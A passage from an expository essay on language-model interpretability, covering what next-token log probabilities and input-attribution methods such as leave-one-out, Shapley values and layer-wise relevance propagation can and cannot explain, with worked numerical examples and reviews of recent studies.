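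This reply is convincing for many purposes. An engineer who can change 1995 to 1998 by swapping a feature has useful knowledge of the model, even if someone else could divide the computation differently. But a person who asks why the model produced an output wants to know what happened in that run, and accounts that predict equally well can give different answers. When both inputs to the XOR network are 1, one formula explains the output of 0 by a step that detected both inputs and overrode "A or B". The other explains it by two steps that each checked for one input without the other and did not find it. Both formulas predict every output and passed the intervention test. Both may be accurate summaries of the same activations, but then neither establishes which steps the network took.

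Another experiment by Yavuz shows that control can fail to explain an answer even when there is no rival account. Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin in favour of the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The same approach lowered the margin by 24 per cent on ten new questions, so the group did well by the pragmatic standard. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The neurons therefore help to explain why the margin was so large, but not why the model chose Paris over Stockholm.

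To answer that question, an account has to identify something that differed between this run and a run with another answer, and show by intervention that the difference mattered. If several accounts pass this test, the evidence supports only what they have in common. In both the feature graph and the Clock algorithm, the model works out the last digit of 36 + 59 separately from the approximate size of the sum. Which features do this depends on how Anthropic trained the replacement model. Neither account includes the carried 1 that the model described.

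## What next-token probabilities explain

A language model computes one next-token distribution at each step, and researchers can obtain it without choosing features, a corrupted prompt or an ablation. An explanation based on this distribution therefore avoids most of the disputes about circuits, which arise because researchers can propose several circuits for the same answer. Its weakness is that people often treat the probabilities, which only measure how likely an output is, as reasons for that output.

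### The numbers available at one step

Providers' APIs usually report log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. In the museum example, YES has a log probability of −0.13 and NO has −2.13. A value of 0 means certainty, and lower values mean less likely tokens.

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log P(i) = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The last term is the same for every token, so subtracting one log probability from another cancels it. The difference between −0.13 and −2.13 is 2, which is the margin. A researcher can therefore recover the margin between any two tokens the interface lists without seeing the logits. Only the overall level of the logits is missing, and it doesn't affect the probabilities.

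Entropy summarises how spread out the distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i P(i) \log_2 P(i).$$

Entropy is 0 bits if one token has all the probability, 1 bit if two tokens have half each, and 0.53 bits for the museum question. Swapping the probabilities of YES and NO would leave it at 0.53, so entropy shows how open the choice was but not which token was more likely.

### Reading a text through its alternatives

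*LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) presents a browser tool, designed for close reading in the humanities, that colours each token of a response by its probability and lists the most likely alternatives. In the main example, Gemini 2.0 Flash describes an essay by Italo Calvino and writes "concerning" as its 26th token, with a probability of 11.8 per cent. Three other tokens were more likely: "the" at 15.1 per cent, "through" at 13.9 and "in" at 12.8. GPT-4o's 26th token was "and", at 49.3 per cent, and a full stop had a probability of 37.2 per cent.

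The list is useful because it shows that Gemini produced "concerning" partly by chance. A critic who built an interpretation on that word would be interpreting a random draw. But Berry also argues that another token would have changed the shape of the argument, which the list can't show because it covers only one step. Gemini might have made the same point after "through". Testing this requires resampling, which means generating many continuations from each alternative.

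An unlikely opening token can have little effect on whether a model's answer is correct. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to begin their solutions to school maths problems with less likely tokens. Gemma4-31B-it assigned a probability of 0.995 to its top opening token and about 0.0000003 to its twentieth most likely, yet it was right about equally often after either. The version without instruction tuning had much less concentrated probabilities, but its accuracy fell from 70 per cent after the top token to 55 per cent after the twentieth.

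LLMbench's entropy figures understate how much more open Gemini's choice was than GPT-4o's. The tool gives 2.315 bits for Gemini's 26th token, which is the entropy of the five listed tokens after their probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Those five have only 65.3 per cent of the probability. The full entropy would be 2.44 bits if a single token had all the rest, and about 4.7 bits if 100 tokens shared it equally. GPT-4o's five listed tokens have 99.7 per cent, so its figure of 1.567 bits is nearly right.

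Berry acknowledges that high entropy may reflect a point where the argument could go in different directions or an arbitrary choice among near-synonyms. Low entropy is just as ambiguous, since a token may be nearly certain only because grammar or spelling requires it.

### Belief tracing

*OPAL* (Zaeed, Islam and Inđić, 2025) makes a stronger claim for log probabilities. The system gives GPT-4o the code of a GPU program and measurements of what slows it down, and asks for a faster version. A procedure called belief tracing then takes the log probability of each token in the response, joins tokens into phrases that also occur in the prompt, and ranks the phrases. Zaeed and colleagues interpret the ranking as showing which keywords in the prompt most influenced the recommendation. In one case, GPT-4o told the compiler that certain pointers do not overlap, and the top phrases included "coalescing",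 "pointers" and "memory access".

Ranking the words in GPT-4o's response by probability can't show which part of the prompt decided the answer, because the probabilities belong to words the model wrote, not words it read. A phrase from the prompt gets a score only if the response repeats it, and the score depends on how predictable the phrase was at that point. Suppose a prompt says that a museum closes only on Tuesday and asks whether it is open on Monday. If the model answers "The museum is open on Monday because it closes only on Tuesday," the word "museum" might have a probability of 0.99 and "Tuesday" only 0.7, even if the sentence about Tuesday decided the answer.

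The published formula adds a second problem. It defines the belief score of a token $x$ as

$$B(x) = \exp\left(-\alpha \log P(x)\right), \qquad \alpha = 2,$$

which equals $1/P(x)^2$. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets a score of 1.23, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets 100. Zaeed and colleagues describe the scores as lying between 0 and 1, with lower scores for less likely tokens, but the formula does the opposite. The software may use a different sign. If it uses the printed one, the top keywords are the most surprising words in the response.

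In the same paper, Zaeed and colleagues got better evidence of influence by varying which measurements they put in the prompt. Without any measurements, GPT-4o suggested no improvements. For one program, two kinds of measurement each led to changes that cut the running time by more than 45 per cent, while a third kind alone led to a cut of only 1.2 per cent. These results show that the measurements affected GPT-4o's suggestions, but not which words in the measurements mattered.

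### What the distribution leaves out

The model loses far more information when it adds up its components' contributions than when it later applies the softmax function, which discards little. One model might reach the margin of 2 through a few small contributions in favour of YES, and another through one head that adds 10 and a second that subtracts 8. Both give YES a probability of 0.88, and their distributions don't distinguish them. But if removing the first head from the second model took away its 10 and changed nothing else, the margin would fall to −8 and the probability of YES to 0.0003.

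The decoding rule also affects the odds of each answer. With a temperature $T$, it divides every logit by $T$ before the softmax:

$$P_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

For the museum question, this gives:

| Temperature | Margin after division | P(YES) | P(NO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The activations and the original logits are identical in all three rows. The change from 0.98 to 0.73 comes from a setting outside the network, so it is not evidence that the model's confidence fell.

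Some decoding rules also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85 at temperature 1, it would keep only YES, and the model would never answer NO despite giving it a probability of 0.12. Predicting how often an answer will appear therefore requires knowing both the distribution and the decoding rule.

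An interface may report log probabilities from before or after the temperature adjustment. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to 1 so that the reported values would match the unscaled distribution. Opal sent its requests at a temperature of 0.15. If an interface applied that setting before reporting the museum answer, the margin would rise from 2 to 13.3 and the probability of NO would fall from 0.12 to about 0.000002. Almost every token would look certain at that setting. A researcher can check for this by requesting the same first token at two temperatures and comparing the reported margins.

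### What providers return

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can read the whole distribution. Commercial providers return a short list of tokens or nothing. Berry and Wasson and colleagues both report that Anthropic provides no log probabilities for Claude. The second group queried five other models between January and April 2026, with reasoning switched off, and asked each to choose between two situations labelled 1 and 2:

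| Model | Tokens requested | Average probability of the two labels together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 0.9999 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5 | 0.9999 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8 | 0.9999 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 0.989 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, run locally | All | 0.984 |

These are the numbers the researchers requested, and the limits can be higher. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) gives a maximum of 20 for both OpenAI and DeepSeek.

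Access to log probabilities is worst for models that reason before they answer. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page warns that support for settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a contributor writes that log probabilities have been missing for reasoning models since o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, suggests that GPT-5.2 may have stopped providing them too, although users' reports are weak evidence of a provider's policy. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, lists Gemini 2.0 Flash among the models without log probabilities, but Berry obtained them from it.

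*Survey Response Generation* (2025) warns that some answer options may get no probability when a provider returns only the top tokens. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) handles this by adding up the probabilities of the valid answers among the top five tokens and excluding a case from full-distribution analyses if they total less than 0.90. When a model writes a number digit by digit, the same experiment calculates the probability of "23" as the probability of "2" times the probability of "3" after it. It counts a first token of "2" as the answer 2 only if the response then ends.

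When a model doesn't provide log probabilities, researchers can estimate the distribution by asking it the same question repeatedly. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used ten samples at temperature 1 for such models. So few samples can miss a possible answer. In the museum example, there is a 28 per cent chance that all ten would be YES, which would make NO look impossible.

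### When the first token is not the answer

Many tests of language models use multiple-choice questions. Researchers often score them by comparing the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the first token of the response, without letting the model write anything. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked whether the highest-scoring letter matches the answer the model goes on to write. They used six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, always taking the most likely token, and trained a classifier to identify the chosen option in the written text. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the results in per cent were:

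| Model | Mismatches | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |

Overall accuracy hides much of the problem. Mistral 7B v0.2 has almost the same accuracy by both methods, although one answer in ten differs.

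On 414 survey questions about public issues, mismatches reached 66.2 per cent for Llama 2 7B. Refusals explain part of this, because the first-token method can assign an answer to a model that would have declined to give one. Llama 2 7B declined to answer up to about half of the survey questions and every MMLU question in the category "moral scenarios". But a considerable share of the mismatches did not involve refusals.

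Asking the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatches for five of the six models but did not eliminate them. Showing an example of the format often increased them. When the example ended with "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C as Llama 2 70B's answer about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when the model was only told to start with a letter. The written answers were more evenly distributed.

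First-token probabilities can be correct even when they don't match the answers a model gives in its full responses. Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.95 as its first token, C 0.03 and A 0.02. If we compare only the letters and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, C gets 60 per cent. That figure is correct for the one response in twenty that starts with a letter, but the other nineteen may mostly give A as their final answer.

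A response can start with an option letter that isn't the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article. One remedy is to write the beginning of the response for the model, such as "My answer is", and read the next token. This puts the measurement at the right position, but it describes what the model would say after words it might not have chosen, and it leaves a model that would have refused no natural way to do so.

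In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that Gemma 7B's written answer differed from its first-token answer on 56.8 per cent of MMLU questions. Its accuracy was 50.8 per cent by written answers and 30.2 per cent by first token. Gemma usually began with "Answer:", so the researchers also tried reading its third token, but this made the results only slightly more stable. Written answers changed less than first-token answers when the researchers introduced typing errors, swapped words or reordered the options, except for Mistral 7B, which already had few mismatches. Stability is one reason to prefer written answers in a test, but the stronger reason is that users see the written answers.

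### Newer models and the order of the options

The mismatch rates come from models released in 2023 and early 2024 and shouldn't be applied to current ones. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that the log probabilities of OLMo-7B, a small open model, nearly matched the frequencies of its answers when it responded to each survey question 100 times. The average Wasserstein distance between the two distributions was 0.034. This distance measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to make them equal. The five models that Wasson and colleagues tested put at least 98 per cent of their probability on the two labels, so they were unlikely to begin with a preamble like "Sure".

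But that experiment also shows that a clean first-token answer may not reflect the content of the question. The models had to say which of two situations was morally worse, and their choices implied a ranking of seven principles, such as loyalty and physical care. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the two situations changed the ranking or, where the choices were too inconsistent to give one, changed the inconsistencies. In one set of questions, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst in one order and sixth worst in the other.

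When Wasson and colleagues averaged the probabilities over all sets and both orders, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same sensible ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. Each probability was accurate for its own prompt, but averaging hid the differences between sets and made these models' values look consistent.

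Wasson and colleagues did not compare these probabilities with full written answers, and they switched reasoning off. If a model reasons first, its first token is not its answer, so the old method of scoring answers by first-token probabilities doesn't apply.

### One meaning in several wordings

In one variation of the museum example from the first section, the token "Yes" has a probability of 0.71, "YES" has 0.26 and "NO" has 0.04. Someone who looked only at "YES" would conclude that the model probably did not think the museum was open, although "Yes" and "YES" together have 96 per cent of the probability. Such a split can also change which answer ranks first. If three ways of saying yes have 0.2 each and one way of saying no has 0.4, the most likely single response is no, even though yes has a total probability of 0.6.

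Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a medical example. With one prompt, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. With a reworded prompt containing the same information, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The more likely phrase changes, but the total probability of an urgent response is 0.60 both times.

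The usual solution is to group responses by meaning and add up their probabilities. In Dixon's first prompt, the other probabilities are 0.25 for routine follow-up, 0.10 for insufficient information and 0.05 for everything else. The entropy is 1.98 bits with the two urgent phrases counted separately and 1.49 bits with them combined. The difference of about half a bit is uncertainty about wording alone. Kuhn and colleagues introduced entropy over grouped meanings in 2023 and called it semantic entropy. According to Toney-Wails and Wails, it predicted whether a model's answers were accurate better than entropy over token sequences did.

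Grouping makes the explanation depend partly on the researcher, who has to decide which phrases mean the same thing. A doctor might treat "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" as different instructions. Dixon therefore fixes the groups in advance and keeps a separate category for responses that fit none of them. He also stresses that 0.60 is the probability of urgent language, not of the patient needing urgent care. Estimating the patient's need requires calibration against known cases.

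First tokens can cause the opposite error, because two different answers may begin the same way. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "Adam Lambert" when the right answer is "Adam Smith". The probability of "Adam" covers both. The same paper examined 128 wrong answers by Qwen3.5-9B in which the most likely token was wrong, but tokens that could begin the right answer had at least 20 per cent of the probability, which the top token alone would not show.

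### A die that always shows four

People sometimes interpret a token's probability as the model's estimate of how likely a real-world event is. Toney-Wails and Wails tested this with ten prompts about events with known odds, such as flipping a coin or picking a playing card. They asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model to give only the result, five times with a plain prompt and five times with one that specified a fair or random choice.

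Every response was valid, but the probabilities were far from the true odds. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek both answered "heads" to every coin flip, with a probability of at least 0.998, and "4" to every roll of a die. GPT-4.1 gave "4" a probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt specified a fair die. The correct probability is about 0.17. Asking for a random choice lowered GPT-4.1's average probability for the card it named from 0.4 to 0.13, but raised DeepSeek's from 0.6 to 0.994, almost always for the seven of hearts.

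Toney-Wails and Wails describe GPT-4.1 as nearly perfectly aligned in two cases because they measure the difference between the model's probability and the true one. Those results are also poor when measured by ratio. GPT-4.1 gave the bingo balls it picked an average probability of 0.04, three times the true 0.013, and the dates it picked 0.028, about ten times the true 0.0027.

In conversation, both models could state the correct odds. A model can state these odds correctly and still write the same number nearly every time it is asked for a roll. The probability of 0.96 is faithful to GPT-4.1's output because it describes what the model will write when asked for a roll, rather than the odds of a fair die.

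DeepSeek's service may have sampled from a narrower distribution than the one it reported. It answered "4" to the plain prompt all five times, although the average reported probability of "4" was only about 0.3. If the service had drawn independently from the reported distribution, the chance of five fours would have been less than 1 in 100.

### From the odds of a token to a decision

For the museum question, "the model had an 88 per cent chance of writing YES next" is faithful if the 0.88 comes from the distribution the decoding rule used. If the interface returns probabilities from before temperature scaling and the service samples at a temperature other than 1, the researcher has to convert them first. The statement also applies only to that prompt and the text written so far.

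"The model gave 88 per cent to the answer that the museum is open" is a claim about meaning. It holds only if YES stands for the whole answer, with no preamble, refusal or reversal likely to follow, and if every other way of saying yes has negligible probability or is included in the total. The listed tokens must also cover nearly all of the probability. Sampling a few full responses is a quick way to check whether the label and the written answer agree. If the model reasoned before answering, the 88 per cent applies only to the last step, when the reasoning may already have determined the answer.

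To conclude that the model judged the museum to be open, a researcher also has to rule out a preference for the label YES. Swapping the order of YES and NO in the instruction and asking about Tuesday would both help, because a model that tends to answer YES to every question may give it a probability above 0.5 even when the museum is closed. Showing that the model answered YES because of the sentence about Tuesday still requires an intervention, such as deleting that sentence.

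## Measuring which parts of the prompt changed the answer's probability

A researcher can find out what in a prompt made an answer likely by changing the prompt and measuring how much the answer's probability changes. This is called input attribution. It can work without access to the model's activations, and its result is causal because the change to the prompt produced the change in probability. Choosing what to change and interpreting the result are both difficult.

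### Leaving out one part at a time

In leave-one-out, a researcher deletes one part of the prompt and measures how far the log probability of the original answer falls. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines the score in this way. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $x_{\setminus i}$ for the prompt without part $i$,

$$\text{LOO}_i = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_{\setminus i}).$$

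In the museum example, deleting the sentence about opening days lowers the probability of YES from 0.88 to 0.55, so that sentence scores $\log 0.88 - \log 0.55 = 0.47$. Deleting the sentence about children lowers the probability only to 0.87, for a score of 0.01.

Scoring each part takes a separate run of the model, which adds up to a lot of computation for a prompt with hundreds of sentences. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are enough to approximate all the scores at once. Existing shortcuts include reusing stored computations and running a proxy model in place of the original. Scores from a proxy are faithful to the original model only if both models respond to deletions in the same way.

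### A fact stated twice

Suppose the prompt states the opening days twice. The model gives YES a probability of 0.88 if the prompt contains at least one copy, and 0.50 if it contains neither. Deleting only one copy doesn't change the probability, so leave-one-out gives each copy a score of 0, although the two together raised the probability by 0.38.

Shapley values avoid this by averaging what a part adds over every order in which a researcher could add the parts to the prompt. If $v(S)$ is the probability of the answer when the prompt contains only the parts in $S$, and $S_\pi^i$ is the set of parts that come before part $i$ in order $\pi$, the Shapley value of part $i$ is

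$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(S_\pi^i \cup \{i\}) - v(S_\pi^i)\right].$$

With two copies, there are only two orders:

| Order | Copy A adds | Copy B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.38 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The two values add up to the full 0.38. Measured by the margin, which rises from 0 to 2, each copy would get 1.

Partial overlap causes a milder version of the problem. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a task shared by several language-model agents, in which two agents had reference scores of 3 and 11 but leave-one-out scores of 0 and 8. The paper presents this as a case without redundancy. However, the same figures would result if the first agent alone scored 6, the second alone 14, and both together 14, in which case the second agent would make the first redundant.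 *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) also reports that leave-one-out can fail on redundant text when it is used to choose which passages to keep in a prompt.

Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation, because a prompt with 20 sentences has more than a million possible subsets. Researchers therefore usually average over a random sample of orders, but *TracLLM* (2025) notes that a small sample gives poor estimates and a large one is very slow for long prompts. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses a separate nearest-neighbour model for the attribution. Its values are exact for that model but may not be right for the language model.

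### Why YES and not NO

A part of the prompt can make YES more likely than NO, or it can make a one-word answer more likely than any other response. Suppose that removing the instruction "Answer YES or NO" makes the model usually begin with "The", so the probability of YES falls from 0.88 to 0.022 and that of NO from 0.12 to 0.003. The instruction then has a leave-one-out score of $\log 40$, or 3.7, which is almost eight times the score of the sentence about opening days, even though the instruction did not favour YES over NO.

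In contrastive attribution, a researcher explains why the model preferred one token (the target) to another (the foil). *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) proposed this for language models, with one version that erases words and others that use gradients, because erasing may become impractical for long inputs and many foils. Since the difference between two log probabilities is the margin $m$, the contrastive version of leave-one-out is the change in the margin:

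$$\text{LOO}_i(\text{YES}) - \text{LOO}_i(\text{NO}) = m(x) - m(x_{\setminus i}).$$

The sentence about opening days scores $0.47 - (-1.33) = 1.8$, which is how much the margin falls, from 2 to 0.2. The instruction scores $3.7 - 3.7 = 0$. With "The" as the foil, the instruction would get a large score, so the foil has to match the question.

The same subtraction works inside the model. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) replaces the two vectors that a classifier uses to score two answers with a single vector, their difference $\mathbf{u}$. In a language model, the margin is the dot product of the rescaled final vector and $\mathbf{u}$, so only the part of the final vector that lies along $\mathbf{u}$ affects it. Internal and output-based methods can therefore explain the same quantity, so they can be compared.

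### Long documents

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2025) adapts deletion methods to long inputs. Its framework, MExGen, scores large units such as sentences, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores those. It can use leave-one-out, or it can use C-LIME or L-SHAP, which delete a few parts at a time. C-LIME fits a linear model to the results, while L-SHAP approximates Shapley values using only the text near each part. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of parts.

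To compare methods, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the parts each method ranked highest, up to 20 per cent of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. All three versions of MExGen beat the existing Shapley-based tool PartitionSHAP on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. Leave-one-out was only slightly worse than the other two versions, so exact repetition was probably rare in these news articles and encyclopedia passages.

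Many providers don't return log probabilities, so MExGen can instead use the similarity between the text of the new response and the original as its output measure. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested five such measures and concluded that some of them give explanations close to those based on log probabilities. This seems generous, because BERTScore, which compares the two texts using vectors from another language model, was among the closest, yet its rank correlation with the log-probability scores was only 0.58 for a summarisation model and 0.47 for a question-answering model. Explanations based on BERTScore were still good enough to find influential passages, and when the test measured the fall in log probability, they could outperform PartitionSHAP, which had access to the probabilities.

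Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed explanations to 88 machine-learning practitioners. 57 per cent thought that the BERTScore version better explained how the model had produced its summary, and 35 per cent chose the log-probability version. The researchers infer that nothing may sometimes be lost by having only the text. But the practitioners judged plausibility, not faithfulness. In the deletion tests, explanations based on log probabilities depended least on which output measure the test used.

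### Averaging over a word instead of deleting it

Deleting "Tuesday" from the museum prompt leaves "The museum is open every day except. Entry is free for children." Lyu and colleagues warned that unnatural text like this can by itself lower the answer's probability.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep the word's position but average over all the tokens that could have stood there. The score compares the response's original probability with this average:

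$$A_i = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\sum_w P(y \mid x_{i \to w})\, P(w \mid x_{<i}, x_{>i})}.$$

Here $x_{i \to w}$ is the prompt with token $w$ at position $i$, and $x_{<i}$ and $x_{>i}$ are the text before and after it. The model directly provides the probability of $w$ given only the text before it. Bayes' rule adds the information from the text after it:

$$P(w \mid x_{<i}, x_{>i}) \propto P(w \mid x_{<i})\, P(x_{>i} \mid x_{<i}, w).$$

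Suppose that only three words are possible after "except", and that the rest of the prompt, which asks about Monday, is twice as likely after "Monday" as after the others:

| Word | Probability from earlier text | Relative likelihood of later text | Weight in the average | P(YES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.50 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Tuesday | 0.25 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Sunday | 0.25 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.88 |

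The average probability of YES is about 0.33, so "Tuesday" scores $\log(0.88/0.33)$, or about 1. A negative score would mean that the response is more likely, on average, with other tokens in that position.

This removes most of the unnatural prompts, but redundancy is still a problem. Shilpika and colleagues found that most tokens with near-zero scores were ones that the rest of the prompt already implied. If the museum prompt stated the opening days twice, the second copy would make "Tuesday" in the first copy almost certain. The average would then hardly differ from the original probability, so the score would be close to 0. Shilpika and colleagues also calculate how uncertain each token is given the rest of the prompt, which helps to separate these tokens from ones that the context did not determine and that had no effect.

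The method also requires a lot of computation, because it calculates the response's probability with every token in the vocabulary at every position. Shilpika and colleagues tested it on eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and on seven prompts. Labels such as "Question" often had high scores, which may reflect the format of the response more than its content. A contrastive version of the method could separate the effects of format and content.

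### Passing scores back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scores the same inputs using the model's internal computation. It starts with the model's output score and works backwards to the input tokens, dividing the score at each layer among the units that contributed to it. This takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the prompt is. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses a variant called AttnLRP to trace the margin between a wrong token and a plausible alternative, citing its faithfulness compared with other methods.

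You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, tested whether its scores agree with leave-one-out. They identified two sources of disagreement, the first of which is multiplication. Attention multiplies queries by keys and weights by values, and AttnLRP splits the score equally between two multiplied quantities. If a network multiplies three inputs, the result then depends on the order of multiplication. With inputs of 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24 either way:

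| Input | AttnLRP, $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | AttnLRP, $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 2$ | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| $x_2 = 3$ | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| $x_3 = 4$ | 12 | 6 | 24 |

You et al. consider this a flaw because two networks that compute the same function should get the same explanation. That is right for explanations of how much each input mattered, but explanations of the internal steps could legitimately differ, since one network computes 6 along the way and the other computes 12. Leave-one-out also has a weakness here, because setting any input to zero removes the whole output of 24, so the three scores add up to 72. Shapley values would be 8 each, which add up to 24.

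The second source of disagreement is the softmax inside attention. AttnLRP uses a straight-line approximation around the original attention scores, which can be far off when removing a word changes them a lot. Another variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and passes the score back only through the value vectors. You and colleagues compared the methods on BERT, a language model from 2018, which they trained to classify short film-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). They also removed words from most to least relevant and then in the opposite order. A larger gap between the two results means that the method better separated important words from unimportant ones:

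| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Gap, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention combined across layers | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |

Ignoring the softmax more than doubled the correlation on short sentences but made almost no difference on full reviews. The increase on short sentences was mainly due to the middle and late layers.

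A low correlation with leave-one-out is not enough to show that LRP is unfaithful. On full reviews, both LRP variants agreed poorly with leave-one-out but had gaps more than twice as large. This is probably because the verdict appears many times in a long review, so removing any one word has little effect and leave-one-out ranks the words badly. The combined attention weights did worse than LRP on both measures. These results come from one small model, and You and colleagues acknowledge that masking words may create unusual inputs.

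### Scoring an explanation by deletion

The gap in the table is a deletion-based faithfulness score, like comprehensiveness and sufficiency. All such scores rest on the assumption that the model's answer depends on the input. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, masked the words that an explanation had picked out and checked whether the predicted label changed. Before further training, several open models were close to random accuracy on two of the three datasets. If a model gives almost every example the same label, masking words rarely changes the label, however good or bad the explanation is. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that low accuracy may be why earlier faithfulness tests were inconclusive.

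Removing whole words also creates unnatural inputs. Some researchers therefore use a softer test, in which each word's vector stays in the input with a probability equal to the word's importance score and otherwise becomes zero. If $\Delta$ is the distance between the original next-token distribution and the one after this change, and $\Delta_0$ is the distance when every vector is zero, the soft sufficiency score is

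$$\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta)}{\Delta_0}.$$

A score of 1 means that the retained words reproduce the original distribution.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a bias in this test. A method that gives high scores to many words retains more of the text, and this alone can raise its sufficiency. For Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews, they found:

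| Method | Average number of words retained | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Size of the gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention in the last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second, ahead of methods that use information from the model.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method retains the same expected share of words. Suppose one method gives two words scores of 0.81 and 0.25, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.5. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first retains 1.06 words on average and the second 1.4. Raising the first pair to the power ½ gives 0.9 and 0.5, so the two methods now get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and summarise the results in one number.

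After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models tested. But when the test removed important words instead of keeping them, random scores still did better than some methods on both models. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, did best on this removal test, and they acknowledge that they designed it to produce the kind of scores that soft tests are suited to.

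### Whether the test is circular

Deletion tests favour methods that measure the effect of deletion. If a test deletes one part at a time and measures the fall in log probability, no method can beat leave-one-out, because leave-one-out is the same measurement. Similarly, in the experiments with MExGen, explanations generally did best when the test used the same output measure as the explanation. AT2 learns how much weight to give each attention head from deletion experiments, which partly explains its success on deletion tests.

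One reply is that the researcher asked about the input's effect on the output. Someone who wants to know how much YES depended on the sentence about Tuesday can delete it and measure the change, without confirming the result by a different kind of method. This seems right, but it means that passing the deletion test is informative only for methods that compute their scores in another way. Leave-one-out gets a perfect result on single deletions by definition, because its scores are the measured effects of those deletions. A good result for LRP or a gradient, however, shows that a calculation that takes little compute can predict the effects of real deletions.

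The circularity is also only partial. Leave-one-out did worse than LRP on the film reviews because that test removed many words together, and the effects of deleting single words don't determine the effect of deleting several at once. A researcher can reduce the circularity further by testing an explanation with a different output measure or a different way of changing the text. The best evidence for log-probability explanations in MExGen is therefore that they also did well when the test measured the similarity of the responses.

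### From inputs to mechanism

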